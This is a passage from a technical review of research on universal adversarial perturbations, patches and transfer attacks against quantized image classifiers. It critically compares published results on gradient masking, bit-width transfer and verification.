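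They then attacked the same networks with UAPs computed on other networks. UAPs from the full-precision network and the pruned networks reached evasion rates of at least 67%. The UAP from PP2 reached 77% to 79%, according to the workshop slides of Matachana and colleagues.

A white-box attacker can use any pattern within the budget, including the one from PP2, so each of the three quantized networks has an allowed UAP that causes at least 77% errors. On each network, the white-box attack's error rate was at least 14 points lower than that of the PP2 pattern. Clean errors can't explain the difference, because both attacks target the same networks and start from the same evasion rate.

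Rounding away the perturbation can't explain it either. A quantized network rounds its activations the same way wherever the perturbation came from, so if rounding removed UAPs, it should have weakened the one from PP2 as well. The difference is in the gradient the attacker followed. PP2 doesn't round its activations and gives the attacker true gradients, while the quantized networks give only a substitute. Matachana and colleagues conclude that the quantized networks mask their gradients and that quantization can give a false sense of security. In the transfer attacks on CIFAR-10, the quantized networks even did worse than the full-precision network.

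The gain appeared at larger budgets, which also counts against the rounding explanation because rounding should help most at small ε. This evidence is weaker, since a weak attack causes few errors for rounding to prevent. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for pixel-level attacks, with 2- and 4-bit networks more accurate than the 32-bit network at small ε but losing accuracy faster as ε grew.

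The reversal proves that the white-box attack was weak, but doesn't explain why. PP2 may be a good source, since its UAP also damaged the full-precision network about as much as a white-box attack did. The attack on the quantized networks may also have stopped too early, or settled on a poor pattern that more sample images would have improved. Matachana and colleagues could have checked by starting from the PP2 pattern and continuing on the quantized network, or by scaling down the logits before the attack, but they did neither.

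The experiments also always rounded weights and activations together. If a network with 2-bit weights and full-precision activations had shown no gain in robustness, the rounded activations would be the likely cause of the masking. Without that test, this explanation is only the most plausible guess. The 77% to 79% figure is a lower limit on what a UAP can do to these networks.

### House numbers

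On SVHN, none of the quantized networks resisted white-box UAPs better than the full-precision network. UAPs also generally did less damage to the SVHN networks. Matachana and colleagues suggest that digits vary less in shape and colour than cats, ships and trucks do, which makes them easier to classify and leaves less for a UAP to exploit.

The architecture, the quantizer and the bit-widths were the same on both datasets, so the gain on CIFAR-10 can't be a fixed effect of using 2 to 4 bits. The SVHN results also weaken the masking explanation, because those networks round their activations just as coarsely, yet the attack worked on them about as well as on the full-precision network. The difference between the datasets may come from training. The learning rate first dropped after 80 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 but after only 10 on SVHN, and longer training often makes a network more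 confident and its loss flatter. This is speculation, because the study does not compare training lengths on a single dataset.

### Pushing every image towards one class

Matachana and colleagues also computed a targeted UAP for each of the ten classes, again at ε = 10. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, these UAPs averaged a targeted success rate of 55%. The easiest targets were deer, frog and truck. Quantization lowered the success rate for most classes.

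On SVHN, the full-precision network's success rates were between 55% and 67% for nine of the digits and 43% for the digit 1. The quantized networks' rates were mostly close to these.

The targeted attacks show the same split between the datasets as the untargeted ones. They add little independent evidence, since they use the same networks and gradients. Matachana and colleagues attribute the lower success rates on CIFAR-10 to masking and expect targeted patterns from other networks to do better, but they ran the targeted attacks only in the white-box setting.

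### Are 2 bits safer than 4?

Under the strongest attack, the pattern from PP2, the evasion rates of the 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks are within two points of each other, which is about how much their clean error rates differ. The white-box rates span nine points, but they partly reflect how badly the attack failed on each network, so they can't be used to rank the networks. Matachana and colleagues treat the three bit-widths as a group.

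Shrestha and Großmann tested a wider range in *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024). They used the evenly spaced levels of DoReFa-Net to train a small network on MNIST and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at six bit-widths, leaving the first and last layers unquantized. They computed each UAP on the network it attacked, using the original image-by-image loop with an FGSM step in place of the boundary search. The budgets were again 0.6 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and adversarial accuracy again starts at 100%:

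| Bits | MNIST, accuracy under UAP | CIFAR-10, accuracy under UAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 68.3% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 55.5% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 43.8% | 16.9% |
| 8 | 37.8% | 19.2% |
| 12 | 17.4% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 16.2% | 17.5% |
| Full precision | 11.4% | 17.6% |

On MNIST, accuracy rises with every reduction in bits, but on CIFAR-10 it falls with each reduction from 12 bits to 1. The 1-, 2- and 4-bit CIFAR-10 networks do slightly worse than the full-precision one. Shrestha and Großmann conclude that quantized networks resist UAPs better, but their CIFAR-10 results at low bit-widths contradict this.

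The order of the networks on CIFAR-10 is also weak evidence. Most of them score close to the 10% they would get by always giving the same answer, so they have little room to differ. The 12-bit network scores more than ten points higher than both the 8-bit and the 16-bit one. Nothing about 12 bits would explain that, so two networks can probably differ this much by chance. Each figure is an average over three samples of 1,000 images, but every sample was tested on the same trained networks, so averaging does not remove differences that arose in training.

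The trend on MNIST is too strong to dismiss as chance, but Shrestha and Großmann's other attacks suggest that masking explains part of it. The Boundary Attack works on each image separately and uses only the network's predictions, so a misleading gradient can't stop it. It fooled the networks on nearly every MNIST image at every bit-width. Its perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 5.5 on the full-precision network, 6.3 on the 1-bit network, 4.6 on the 2-bit network and 4.3 on the 4-bit network. A network that is harder to fool should need longer perturbations, so by this measure only the 1-bit network was harder to fool than the full-precision one. These lengths are rough because the attack stopped after 15 rounds.

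The quantized and full-precision networks may differ in more than rounding. Under FGSM, a per-input attack, the 16-bit CIFAR-10 network kept 36.7% accuracy and the full-precision network only 11.9%. At 16 bits the levels are about 0.000015 apart, so rounding could not have removed a perturbation of 0.05. DoReFa-Net also limits every activation to the range from 0 to 1, whatever the number of bits. If the full-precision network lacked this limit, the comparison mixes the effects of rounding and clipping.

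The order of the bit-widths may also depend on the architecture, judging by a related attack. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, tested adversarial patches, which cover a small area of the image with a clearly visible pattern and have no L-infinity budget. They made patches of 6 × 6 pixels on full-precision CIFAR-10 networks and applied them to quantized ones. These are the success rates:

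| Architecture | Full precision | 8-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20 | 85.5% | 83.2% | 81.3% | 77.0% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-56 | 86.6% | 78.5% | 75.8% | 84.5% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | 81.0% | 84.8% | 81.5% | 77.3% | 83.0% |
| VGG-19 | 88.2% | 76.3% | 77.6% | 88.2% | 91.0% |
| AlexNet | 79.2% | 81.4% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 89.0% |

ResNet-20 became steadily more resistant to UAPs as the number of bits fell, while AlexNet became steadily less resistant. Testing only one of them would therefore have led to the wrong general conclusion. Matachana and colleagues tested UAPs on a single architecture, and Shrestha and Großmann tested one architecture per dataset.

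The later paper *TriQDef* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2026) still describes quantization as weakening pixel-level attacks but doing little against patches. The PP2 results cast doubt on that distinction for UAPs, which are pixel-level perturbations but still caused error rates of at least 77% at 2 to 4 bits.

The two direct UAP studies use images no larger than 32 × 32 pixels. Neither varies the precision of weights and activations separately or adapts the UAP attack to masked gradients. They therefore provide little evidence about, for example, a 4-bit network that classifies full-size photographs.

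### Speech and language

Devices such as phones also run quantized speech recognizers and vision-language models, but research on them mostly concerns other threats. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) tests speech recognition with per-input attacks, but only at 32 and 16 bits. One attack made the speech recognizer Whisper produce exactly the attacker's text at 32 bits. When the same model ran in a 16-bit format, the word error rate relative to that text was 79%. This attack makes its perturbation as small as possible, so the altered recording may lie just past the point where the output changes, and a tiny numerical difference can undo it. A UAP pushes many inputs well past that point and would probably be less fragile.

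*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) evaluates vision-language models with 16 quantization methods in more than 700,000 runs. It covers accuracy, how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the detection of unfamiliar inputs, changes in the data, and reliance on misleading cues. Quantization made some models more robust to noise, but robustness to random noise is weak evidence of robustness to a UAP of the same size.

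In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found that a single suffix added to many text prompts affected the 4-bit and 16-bit versions of a language model differently, though the effect was modest.

### A pattern that slows the network down

A perturbation can make some quantized networks use more computing power, a weakness that full-precision networks lack. *QuantAttack* (Baras, Zolfi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this on LLM.int8(), a popular method that decides which numbers to store in 8 bits while the network is running. Very large activations lose too much precision at 8 bits, so the method uses 16 bits to multiply any column of the activation matrix that contains one, and 8 bits for the rest. This saves memory and time as long as large activations are rare.

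The attack creates more of them and tries to leave the predicted class unchanged, so that the answers don't look odd. Baras and colleagues tested a per-input version and a universal one. They computed the universal pattern from 250 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 500 others, using two vision transformers, ViT and DeiT. The perturbation limit was 32 colour steps, about three times what Matachana and colleagues allowed.

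| Effect of the universal pattern | ViT | DeiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Columns multiplied in 16 bits | 3.1 times as many | 2.3 times as many |
| GPU memory | +2.5% | +12.4% |
| Energy | +3.8% | +2.7% |
| Processing time | +3.0% | +3.3% |
| Predictions that stayed the same | 73% | 81% |

An extra 3% of processing time would hardly disable a device, but it is more than the change of less than 1% caused by random noise. The per-input version had a larger effect with half the budget, adding 17% to ViT's memory use and 9% to its processing time. It also works on Whisper, although the recognizer took only 1.4% longer. Baras and colleagues did not test the universal version on speech.

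The attack can also affect other people's images if a server processes several at once. One very large activation is enough to move a whole column to 16 bits, including the parts that belong to other images. One image with a per-input perturbation increased memory use by 11.7% in a batch of two and by 3.5% in a batch of 16.

A network whose precision is fixed in advance can't be slowed down in this way, because it does the same arithmetic for every input. For networks that choose their precision as they run, the supplement to *QuantAttack* proposes capping the share of columns that may use 16 bits. With a cap of 5% per layer, the per-input attack produced about 500 16-bit columns instead of 4,000, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 80.9%.

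## Does a perturbation made at one bit-width work at another?

A perturbation made at one bit-width usually works at another, but less effectively. In the experiments of Matachana and colleagues, the UAP that did the most damage to 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks came from a different network, so a UAP can still work when the precision changes. Other researchers found that perturbations lose much of their effect between bit-widths, and they attribute this to quantization. Part of the loss probably occurs because they trained a separate network for each bit-width, since perturbations also become less effective between separately trained networks of equal precision.

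Universal attacks depend on transfer between bit-widths more than per-input attacks do. A company might run a full-precision network on its servers, an 8-bit version on phones and a 4-bit version in a camera. A per-input attacker with access to all three can compute a new perturbation for each, but an attacker who distributes a single pattern needs it to work on all of them.

### Seven versions of one network

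Shrestha and Großmann ran the broadest test that includes UAPs. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a small network on MNIST, each at six bit-widths from 1 to 16 and at full precision. They then attacked each version and tested the resulting images on all seven versions of that network, which gives 49 source-target pairs per attack.

They compared five attacks:

| Attack | How it chooses the perturbation | Setting on CIFAR-10 |
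| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | One step along the sign of the gradient | ε = 0.05 |
| JSMA | Changes the few pixels that affect the classes most | Up to 5% of pixels |
| Carlini-Wagner | Seeks the smallest change that gives a wrong class a set lead | Lead of 5 between logits |
| Boundary Attack | Starts from a misclassified random image and moves it towards the photograph | 12 rounds |
| UAP | Builds one pattern from many FGSM steps | Budget of 0.1 |

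All five attacks transferred poorly between bit-widths. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the network it was made on every time, and the Boundary Attack almost every time, but neither worked well on other versions of the same network. Among the UAPs, the one made on the 1-bit network transferred best on average, and the one made on the full-precision network transferred worst.

This ranking is less surprising given that six of the seven targets are quantized. DoReFa-Net's limit on activations may set them apart from the full-precision network, in which case an average over the targets would favour a quantized source. The clean accuracies also suggest a difference unrelated to rounding, since the full-precision ResNet-20 reaches 89.1% but the 16-bit version reaches only 84.2%.

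The averages also include each pattern's effect on its source network. In the follow-up study, *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks*, UAPs left the 1-bit network with 11.0% accuracy and the full-precision network with 17.6%. If the same figures apply here, this 6.6-point gap, divided by 7, accounts for about one point of the difference between the two averages.

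Shrestha and Großmann then tried the ResNet-20 perturbations on larger networks: ResNet-44, which has about two and a half times as many weights, and an 11-layer network of a different design with about 17 times as many. The sources kept the same order, with few exceptions for any of the attacks. An attacker who can't see the target could therefore quantize a network of their own at several bit-widths, test which version makes the best source, and use that one. (The larger networks used the same quantizer and the same mix of bit-widths, so any bias towards quantized sources would carry over.)

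Perturbations transferred no better between different bit-widths of the same architecture than between different architectures. This suggests that changing the bit-width is not a small change to a network. If it were, perturbations should transfer better between two ResNet-20s than from a ResNet-20 to another architecture.

The Boundary Attack probably transfers poorly because its search ends close to the source network's decision boundary, so a slightly different boundary in the target network is enough to restore the right answer. Shrestha and Großmann argue instead that the perturbation points the wrong way because the search moves towards the original image. This is unconvincing, since the perturbation is the difference between the final image and the original, whatever route the search took. The Carlini-Wagner attack has the same weakness. It transferred better when they required a larger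 lead for the wrong class, but with a lead above 5 most images became unrecognizable.

### A universal pattern and the attack inside it

Shrestha and Großmann build their UAP from FGSM steps and find that it transfers better than FGSM itself. They suggest that other attacks may also gain from being wrapped in the UAP algorithm. But the two attacks had different budgets:

| | FGSM budget | UAP budget | FGSM length | UAP length |
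| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| MNIST | 0.25 | 0.6 | 7.0 | 16.8 |

(The lengths are Euclidean and assume that every value changes by the full budget.)

They acknowledge the difference and argue that a UAP may be larger because people can still recognize the image. In their MNIST example, at a budget of 0.6, the digits remain legible under the UAP but not under FGSM. That makes sense for MNIST, where only a per-input attack can turn every digit into a grey square. It is less clear that a CIFAR-10 photograph stays more recognizable under a UAP of 0.1 than under an FGSM perturbation of 0.1.

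So the experiment supports a claim about attacks limited by what people can recognize, but it can't show that a UAP transfers better than FGSM at the same ε. Showing that would require running FGSM at 0.1 on CIFAR-10, or the UAP at 0.05.

The UAP's larger budget may not fully explain why it was the stronger attack on other networks. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* reports that on the full-precision CIFAR-10 network the perturbations were made on, FGSM left 11.9% accuracy and the UAP left 17.6%. The UAP was the weaker attack there, despite having twice the budget. A perturbation that closely fits one image and one network may lose more of its effect on a different network.

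### Gradients that point in different directions

One proposed cause of poor transfer is gradient misalignment, meaning that the direction that raises the loss most in the source network may have little effect on the loss in the target. Bernhard and colleagues studied this with per-input attacks on CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows accuracy under BIM, a many-step gradient attack, with ε = 0.03. Bit-widths apply to both weights and activations unless noted.

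| Source of the perturbation | Full-precision target | 1-bit target | 2-bit target | 4-bit target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 89% | 79% | 87% | 88% |
| Full precision | 7% | 64% | 32% | 26% |
| 1-bit weights, full-precision activations | 20% | 64% | 27% | 23% |
| 2-bit | 30% | 68% | 6% | 20% |
| 1-bit | 88% | 66% | 86% | 86% |

The paper calls these results poor transfer, which is fair compared with the white-box attack. But a perturbation made on the full-precision network still lowers the 4-bit network's accuracy from 88% to 26%, a drop no manufacturer would accept.

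The fully binary network is the exception, both as a target and as a source. Perturbations made on other networks lower its accuracy by 11 to 15 points, and perturbations made on it hardly affect the others. Rounding the activations must be responsible, because perturbations made on the network with 1-bit weights and full-precision activations transfer well.

This is partly because BIM already fails on the fully binary network itself, where gradient masking leaves accuracy at 66%. SPSA, a gradient-free attack, lowers that network's accuracy to 16%, but the same perturbations leave the full-precision network at 81%. So even perturbations that fool the binary network mostly fail on other networks.

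Bernhard and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of different networks on the same images. It was close to 0 for every pair, which means the gradients were nearly perpendicular. It was closest to 0 for pairs that included the fully binary network.

A small cosine still leaves an attacker something to work with, however. Suppose the entries of both gradients follow a bell curve around zero, and the cosine between the gradients is ρ. If the loss is roughly linear, a step along the sign of the source's gradient raises the target's loss by about

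ρ × (the rise from a step along the sign of the target's own gradient).

With ρ = 0.1, the transferred step has a tenth of the white-box effect. On a CIFAR-10 image, it would still raise the loss by about 4.4 times the typical change from random noise of the same size (0.1 × 0.8 × √3,072, where 0.8 is the ratio of the average size to the root-mean-square size for a bell curve). If the white-box attack pushes an image far past the decision boundary, a fraction of its effect can be enough to cross it.

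For a UAP, the misalignment may be much smaller than these measurements suggest. Imagine that each image's gradient consists of a part that all images and both networks share, with length 1, and a part specific to that image and network, with length 3. If the specific parts are all perpendicular to each other and to the shared part, the cosine between the two networks' gradients on one image is

1² / (1² + 3²) = 0.1.

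Now average the gradients of 100 images on each network. The shared part keeps its length of 1, but the specific part shrinks to 3/√100 = 0.3, and the cosine becomes

1² / (1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.92.

Two networks can therefore have different gradients on nearly every image and still share the same best universal direction. UAPs would then transfer better than per-input attacks, even at equal budgets. Real gradients probably also contain a component that is specific to one network but common to all its images, and averaging doesn't remove it. Measuring that component would require comparing gradients after averaging them over many images. Bernhard and colleagues compared gradients image by image and then averaged the cosines, so their results apply to per-input attacks.

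### Values that land on the same level

The other proposed cause is what Bernhard and colleagues call the quantization shift phenomenon. A perturbation may depend on a difference between two values in the source model, and the target model may round both to the same level. They apply this explanation to both activations and weights.

Suppose a unit has the weights 0.6 and −0.4. Raising both of its inputs by 0.1 raises its output by 0.02. If the target network binarizes these weights to 0.5 and −0.5, the same change has no effect because the two contributions cancel. But an attacker who follows the sign of the gradient would raise the first input and lower the second, which raises the output by 0.1 in both networks. Rounding the weights is thus more likely to weaken perturbations that depend on small differences between weights than those that depend only on the weights' signs.

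JSMA is vulnerable to changes in bit-width because it ranks pixels by their effect and changes only the top few. Shrestha and Großmann attribute its poor transfer to quantization shift. The example supports this explanation, since rounding can make two pixels equally important even if the source model ranked them far apart. The argument is much weaker for a UAP that changes all 3,072 values by their signs.

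The measurements of Bernhard and colleagues only partly fit the idea that quantization shift is the main cause of poor transfer, which implies that perturbations from a full-precision network should work less and less well as the target loses bits. With only the weights quantized, the target's accuracy under BIM rose slightly, from 27% at 4 bits to 29% at 3 and 33% at 2, but fell to 28% at 1 bit. With activations quantized too, accuracy was 26% at 4 bits, 38% at 3, 32% at 2 and 64% at 1, so the only large increase came with the fully binary network.

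*David and Goliath* (2024) offers better evidence that rounding can remove perturbations. It tests per-input attacks made on 32-bit networks against 16-bit and 8-bit versions for very small devices. As the perturbations grew, the accuracy of the 32-bit and 16-bit networks fell smoothly, but that of the 8-bit network fell in steps, each one after the perturbation passed a threshold. One possible reason is that an 8-bit device stores the image in whole steps, so a change of 1.4 steps becomes a change of 1. Quantization only delayed the damage until the next threshold. Transfer also depended heavily on the combination of attack and network. PGD perturbations transferred to the quantized versions much more easily on one of the three tasks than on the other two.

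Rounding the input much more coarsely has a larger effect. *TREND* (2020) compares ResNet-18 networks with quantized inputs, weights or activations, again under per-input attacks. Networks that reduced the image to 1 or 2 bits were harder to fool with perturbations made on other networks, and transfer to and from them was highly asymmetric. This is plausible because rounding the image acts on each pixel before the first layer can add up many small changes. Transfer attacks still found adversarial examples for networks with coarse inputs.

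### Separate training as a cause

A simpler explanation than either of these is that the networks were trained separately. Bernhard and colleagues trained a network for each bit-width, as did Shrestha and Großmann, so the weights of any two versions may have little in common. To measure how much the difference in precision reduces transfer, both groups would have needed to test the perturbations on a second full-precision network, trained from a different random start. If perturbations lose as much effectiveness on that network as on a 4-bit one, the difference in precision isn't the cause.

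Without that control, the best evidence comes from networks rounded after training, whose weights stay close to the full-precision ones. In Rehman and Shafique's 8-bit networks, perturbations made on the full-precision version did almost as much damage as white-box ones. Their network with quantization-aware training behaved the same way, which would make sense if its training started from the full-precision weights.

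*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* directly compares post-training quantization with quantization-aware training. Under a PGD attack with ε = 0.03, accuracy was 3.2% at full precision, 8.3% after post-training quantization and 52.6% after quantization-aware training. If these perturbations were made on the full-precision network, as the paper's patches were, the results are strong evidence that separate training caused the higher accuracy after quantization-aware training. If the attack was run afresh on each network, gradient masking could explain the gap instead. The patches show a smaller difference in the same direction. An 8 × 8 pixel patch succeeded 88.2% of the time at full precision, 85.2% after post-training quantization to 8 bits and 81.6% after quantization-aware training at 8 bits.

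For an attacker, the way the manufacturer quantized the network may matter more than the number of bits. If a phone runs a rounded copy of a public 32-bit model, a perturbation made on the public model will probably work almost as well as one made on the phone's own network. A 2-bit network that the manufacturer trained from scratch is a harder target.

### Two rankings that disagree

Separate training doesn't explain the sharpest disagreement in this literature, which is between two studies that both tested UAPs on CIFAR-10 networks quantized during training. Matachana and colleagues found that a UAP made on a full-precision ResNet-18 fooled 2- to 4-bit versions on at least 67% of images, more often than UAPs made on those versions did. Shrestha and Großmann found that UAPs made at full precision transferred worst.

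The perturbation budget can't explain the difference in transfer. Shrestha and Großmann found weaker transfer than Matachana and colleagues, even though they allowed larger changes (0.1 versus 0.039).

The papers also measure success differently, but this difference is too small to explain the gap in results. Matachana and colleagues count all errors, and their 2-bit network misclassifies 9.5% of clean images. A UAP that raises the error rate to 67% therefore fools at least 63.5% of the images the network had classified correctly. By Shrestha and Großmann's measure, that would be an adversarial accuracy of about 36% instead of 33%.

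Some of the apparent disagreement between studies is a difference in wording. Bernhard and colleagues call transfer poor when it leaves a 4-bit network with 26% accuracy, while Huckelberry and colleagues present an attack that left an 8-bit network with 38% accuracy as a serious threat. Wording can't explain the disagreement over how source networks rank, because a ranking depends only on the order of the results.

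The algorithm is a more likely explanation. Matachana and colleagues used the batch gradient method, while Shrestha and Großmann used the older image-by-image loop, which stops once the pattern fools a preset share of the images. If the full-precision network is easy to fool, the loop may stop early and leave a weak pattern, whereas on a network that is harder to fool it would take more steps and produce a stronger one. The pattern from the most easily fooled network would then transfer worst. The average size of each pattern would show whether this happened.

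The quantizer may matter as well. Matachana and colleagues let the network learn where to clip its activations, whereas DoReFa-Net fixes the range at 0 to 1. A fixed range could make all the quantized networks differ from the full-precision one. Guesmi and colleagues found such a difference in a ResNet for ImageNet, although with another quantizer. In the deepest of four layers, the edges in the feature maps of the 5-, 4- and 2-bit versions overlapped perfectly, with a score of 1.00, but each version scored only 0.37 with the full-precision one. If UAPs exploit such features, those made on one quantized network should work better on the other quantized networks than those made on a full-precision network.

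An experiment could separate these explanations by computing UAPs with both algorithms, at both budgets, on a full-precision network and on a 4-bit version of it under each quantizer, then counting errors on the same images. If the full-precision network's patterns improve with the batch method alone, the old loop was the problem. If they improve only when the network's activations also stay between 0 and 1, the problem was the clipping. Until someone runs this experiment, a defender can more safely rely on the result from Matachana and colleagues, because it shows that a full-precision network can produce a strong pattern, while a failed transfer in another study shows only that one particular pattern was weak.

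The 1-bit network is the best source of perturbations for Shrestha and Großmann and the worst for Bernhard and colleagues. The two studies differ most in their attacks. Bernhard and colleagues computed a perturbation for each image with ε = 0.03, while Shrestha and Großmann's ranking comes from UAPs with an ε more than three times as large. The straight-through estimator makes errors on single images that can average out over many, so a binary network could be a poor source for per-input attacks and a good one for UAPs. Bernhard and colleagues also used activations of −1 and 1, whereas DoReFa-Net uses 0 and 1. Running both attacks from one binary network at the same ε would show which of these differences matters.

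### Patches

An adversarial patch also works on many images, but it can change only a few pixels, by any amount, while a UAP can change every pixel slightly. A patch of 6 × 6 pixels covers 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 image. If each of its 108 colour values differs from the original by half the full range, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of 5.2, more than twice that of a UAP at the full budget of 10/255. Changes that large move a 2-bit value by at least one level, so rounding alone can't erase them.

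In 2026, Guesmi and colleagues made such patches on full-precision CIFAR-10 networks and applied them to versions with quantization-aware training. They used two methods, LAVAN (short for localized and visible adversarial noise) and GAP, a patch attack from Google. These are the success rates:

| Network and patch | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-56, LAVAN | 86.4% | 83.2% | 76.2% | 73.1% |
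| ResNet-56, GAP | 84.4% | 56.7% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| VGG-19, LAVAN | 89.0% | 85.6% | 79.8% | 77.2% |
| VGG-19, GAP | 95.8% | 59.7% | 48.7% | 40.7% |

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Quantized Neural Networks* concludes that patches remain highly effective at every bit-width. This is true of LAVAN, but GAP loses almost half its success on ResNet-56 and more than half on VGG-19. Most of that loss occurs between full precision and 8 bits, where rounding changes the network least.

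The loss in attack success may be larger than the raw rates show, because the ResNet-56 classifies 89.4% of clean images correctly at full precision but only 78.2% at 2 bits. If the success rate counts every wrong answer, it would be about 22% for the 2-bit network even without a perturbation. Among images that the network would otherwise get right, LAVAN's success would then fall from about 85% to 66%, and GAP's from 83% to 33%.

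Retraining explains only part of this. Guesmi and colleagues also tried dynamic quantization, which rounds an already trained network to 8 bits while it runs. GAP's success rate fell by 2 points to 82.4% on ResNet-56, but from 84.7% to 53.8% on ResNet-20 and from about 96% to 42% on VGG-16. Neither bit-width nor retraining can explain these differences, since all three networks were rounded to 8 bits without retraining.

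The ImageNet results are also inconclusive. LAVAN's success rate on a ResNet-34 fell from 98.1% at full precision to 64.9% at 5 bits and 52.3% at 2 bits. But the group's 2024 paper reports these figures for quantization-aware training and its 2026 paper reports the same figures for post-training quantization, so it is unclear which method was used on the networks tested.

The network used to make a LAVAN patch hardly affects its success. Guesmi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a patch made on ResNet-20 had a success rate of 75.2% on the 2-bit ResNet-56, slightly higher than the 73.1% of a patch made on the full-precision ResNet-56. Moving the patch by 18 pixels in each direction or turning it by 30 degrees lowered its success rate on the 2-bit network by only about three points. Doubling its width and height, so that it covered 14% of the image, raised the rate on that network to 84.9%.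 This suggests that the patch works more by being a conspicuous object than by exploiting the details of one network. Testing a random patch of the same size would show how much of the damage comes from covering part of the image.

The AlexNet results are a reason to be careful with small differences between bit-widths. In the 2024 paper, LAVAN's success rate on AlexNet fell from 82.9% at full precision to 73.5% at 2 bits. The 2026 paper gives 89.0% and 79.2% for what appears to be the same experiment.

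### Gradient texture

Guesmi and colleagues have given three different explanations for why patches transfer between bit-widths. In 2024, they argued that patches keep the gradients of different bit-widths better aligned than pixel-level attacks do, with a cosine similarity of 0.28 between the full-precision and 8-bit networks. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* states that patches aren't sensitive to gradients at all. In 2026, the group found low cosine similarity and concluded that patches transfer because the gradients share the same texture.

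To measure texture, they treat the gradient as a picture. They divide it into cells of 4 × 4 pixels, count how strongly edges run in each direction within a cell, and compare the resulting histograms. This method is called HOG, for histogram of oriented gradients. They also measure how far the edges themselves overlap:

| Pair of networks | Cosine similarity of gradients | Edge overlap | HOG similarity |
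| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision and 5-bit | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Full precision and 4-bit | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Full precision and 2-bit | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| 5-bit and 4-bit | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 5-bit and 2-bit | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 4-bit and 2-bit | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

The HOG similarity is high, but it is almost the same for every pair, even though the cosine similarity varies by a factor of five. The HOG similarity therefore can't predict where a patch will succeed.

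The cosine similarity of 0.81 may also be high for a trivial reason. Histogram entries can't be negative, so even two unrelated histograms point in broadly the same direction. For example, if all the entries of two long histograms are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, their cosine similarity is about (1/2)² / (1/3) = 0.75. Unrelated ordinary gradients have a cosine similarity near 0 because positive and negative terms cancel. To interpret the 0.81, one would need the same score for two unrelated gradients, such as those of different images or plain noise.

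A similarity between the networks that doesn't depend on the patch also can't explain why LAVAN and GAP gave different results. Both transferred between the same networks, but one kept most of its success at 2 bits while the other lost nearly half. Guesmi and colleagues show that penalizing similar gradient texture during training makes patches less successful, but the success rate also drops at full precision, from 43.2% to 32.4%, where the patch isn't transferred between bit-widths.

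## Is any bit-width guaranteed to be safer than another?

No bit-width is guaranteed to be safer than another. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) gives an example of a network that an attacker can fool when its numbers have two binary digits after the point, but not when they have one or three. To know whether a network is safe at a given precision, one therefore has to check it at that precision. Attack experiments can't prove that it is safe, because a different attack might still succeed.

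### Failed attacks and proofs

If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit can go down one grey level out of 255, stay the same or go up one, there are up to 3^784, or about 10^374, different images. A gradient attack tries perhaps a few dozen of them. Finding one that fools the network shows that the network is vulnerable, but an attack that fails may have missed such images, as BIM did on Bernhard and colleagues' fully binary network.

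A verifier is a program that analyzes all these images together. It is sound if it certifies a network as robust on an image only when no perturbation within the budget can cause an error. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the network is robust on the image. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes fail to certify a network that is robust on an image.

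Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network provably classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Accuracy under the worst possible attack is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under any particular attack.

### Finer rounding can reverse an answer

Giacobbe and colleagues use fixed-point numbers, in which a number with F fractional bits is a multiple of 1/2^F. Here is 5/16, rounded to the nearest level:

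| Fractional bits | Nearest levels | Result | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 and 1/2 | 1/2 | +3/16 |
| 2 | 1/4 and 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/16 |
| 3 | 1/4 and 3/8 | 3/8 | +1/16 |

(At three bits 5/16 is exactly halfway and rounds up. A value of 0.32 gives the same three results without a tie.)

In this example, each added bit changes the sign of the error, though it never makes the error larger. A classifier compares numbers, so the sign of the error can matter more than its size. For example, a later unit that switches on above 0.3 is on with one bit, off with two, and on again with three.

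Their example network has one input and two outputs, which I'll call top and bottom after their positions in the diagram. The bottom output simply copies the input. The top output ignores the input and computes a constant in a few steps, and the quantized versions cut off any digits that don't fit:

| Step | 1 fractional bit | 2 fractional bits | 3 fractional bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
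| Multiply by 3/2 | 3/4, cut to 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Subtract from 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 3/4, cut to 1/2 | 3/8, cut to 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Multiply by 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

With three bits nothing needs cutting, so the result is the same as in exact arithmetic.

The network answers "top" if the input is smaller than this constant, so it classifies an input of 3/2 as top at every precision. With a budget of 1, an attacker can raise the input to 5/2. This exceeds the two-bit version's constant of 2 but not the other versions' constants of 3 and 4, so the attack works only on the two-bit version.

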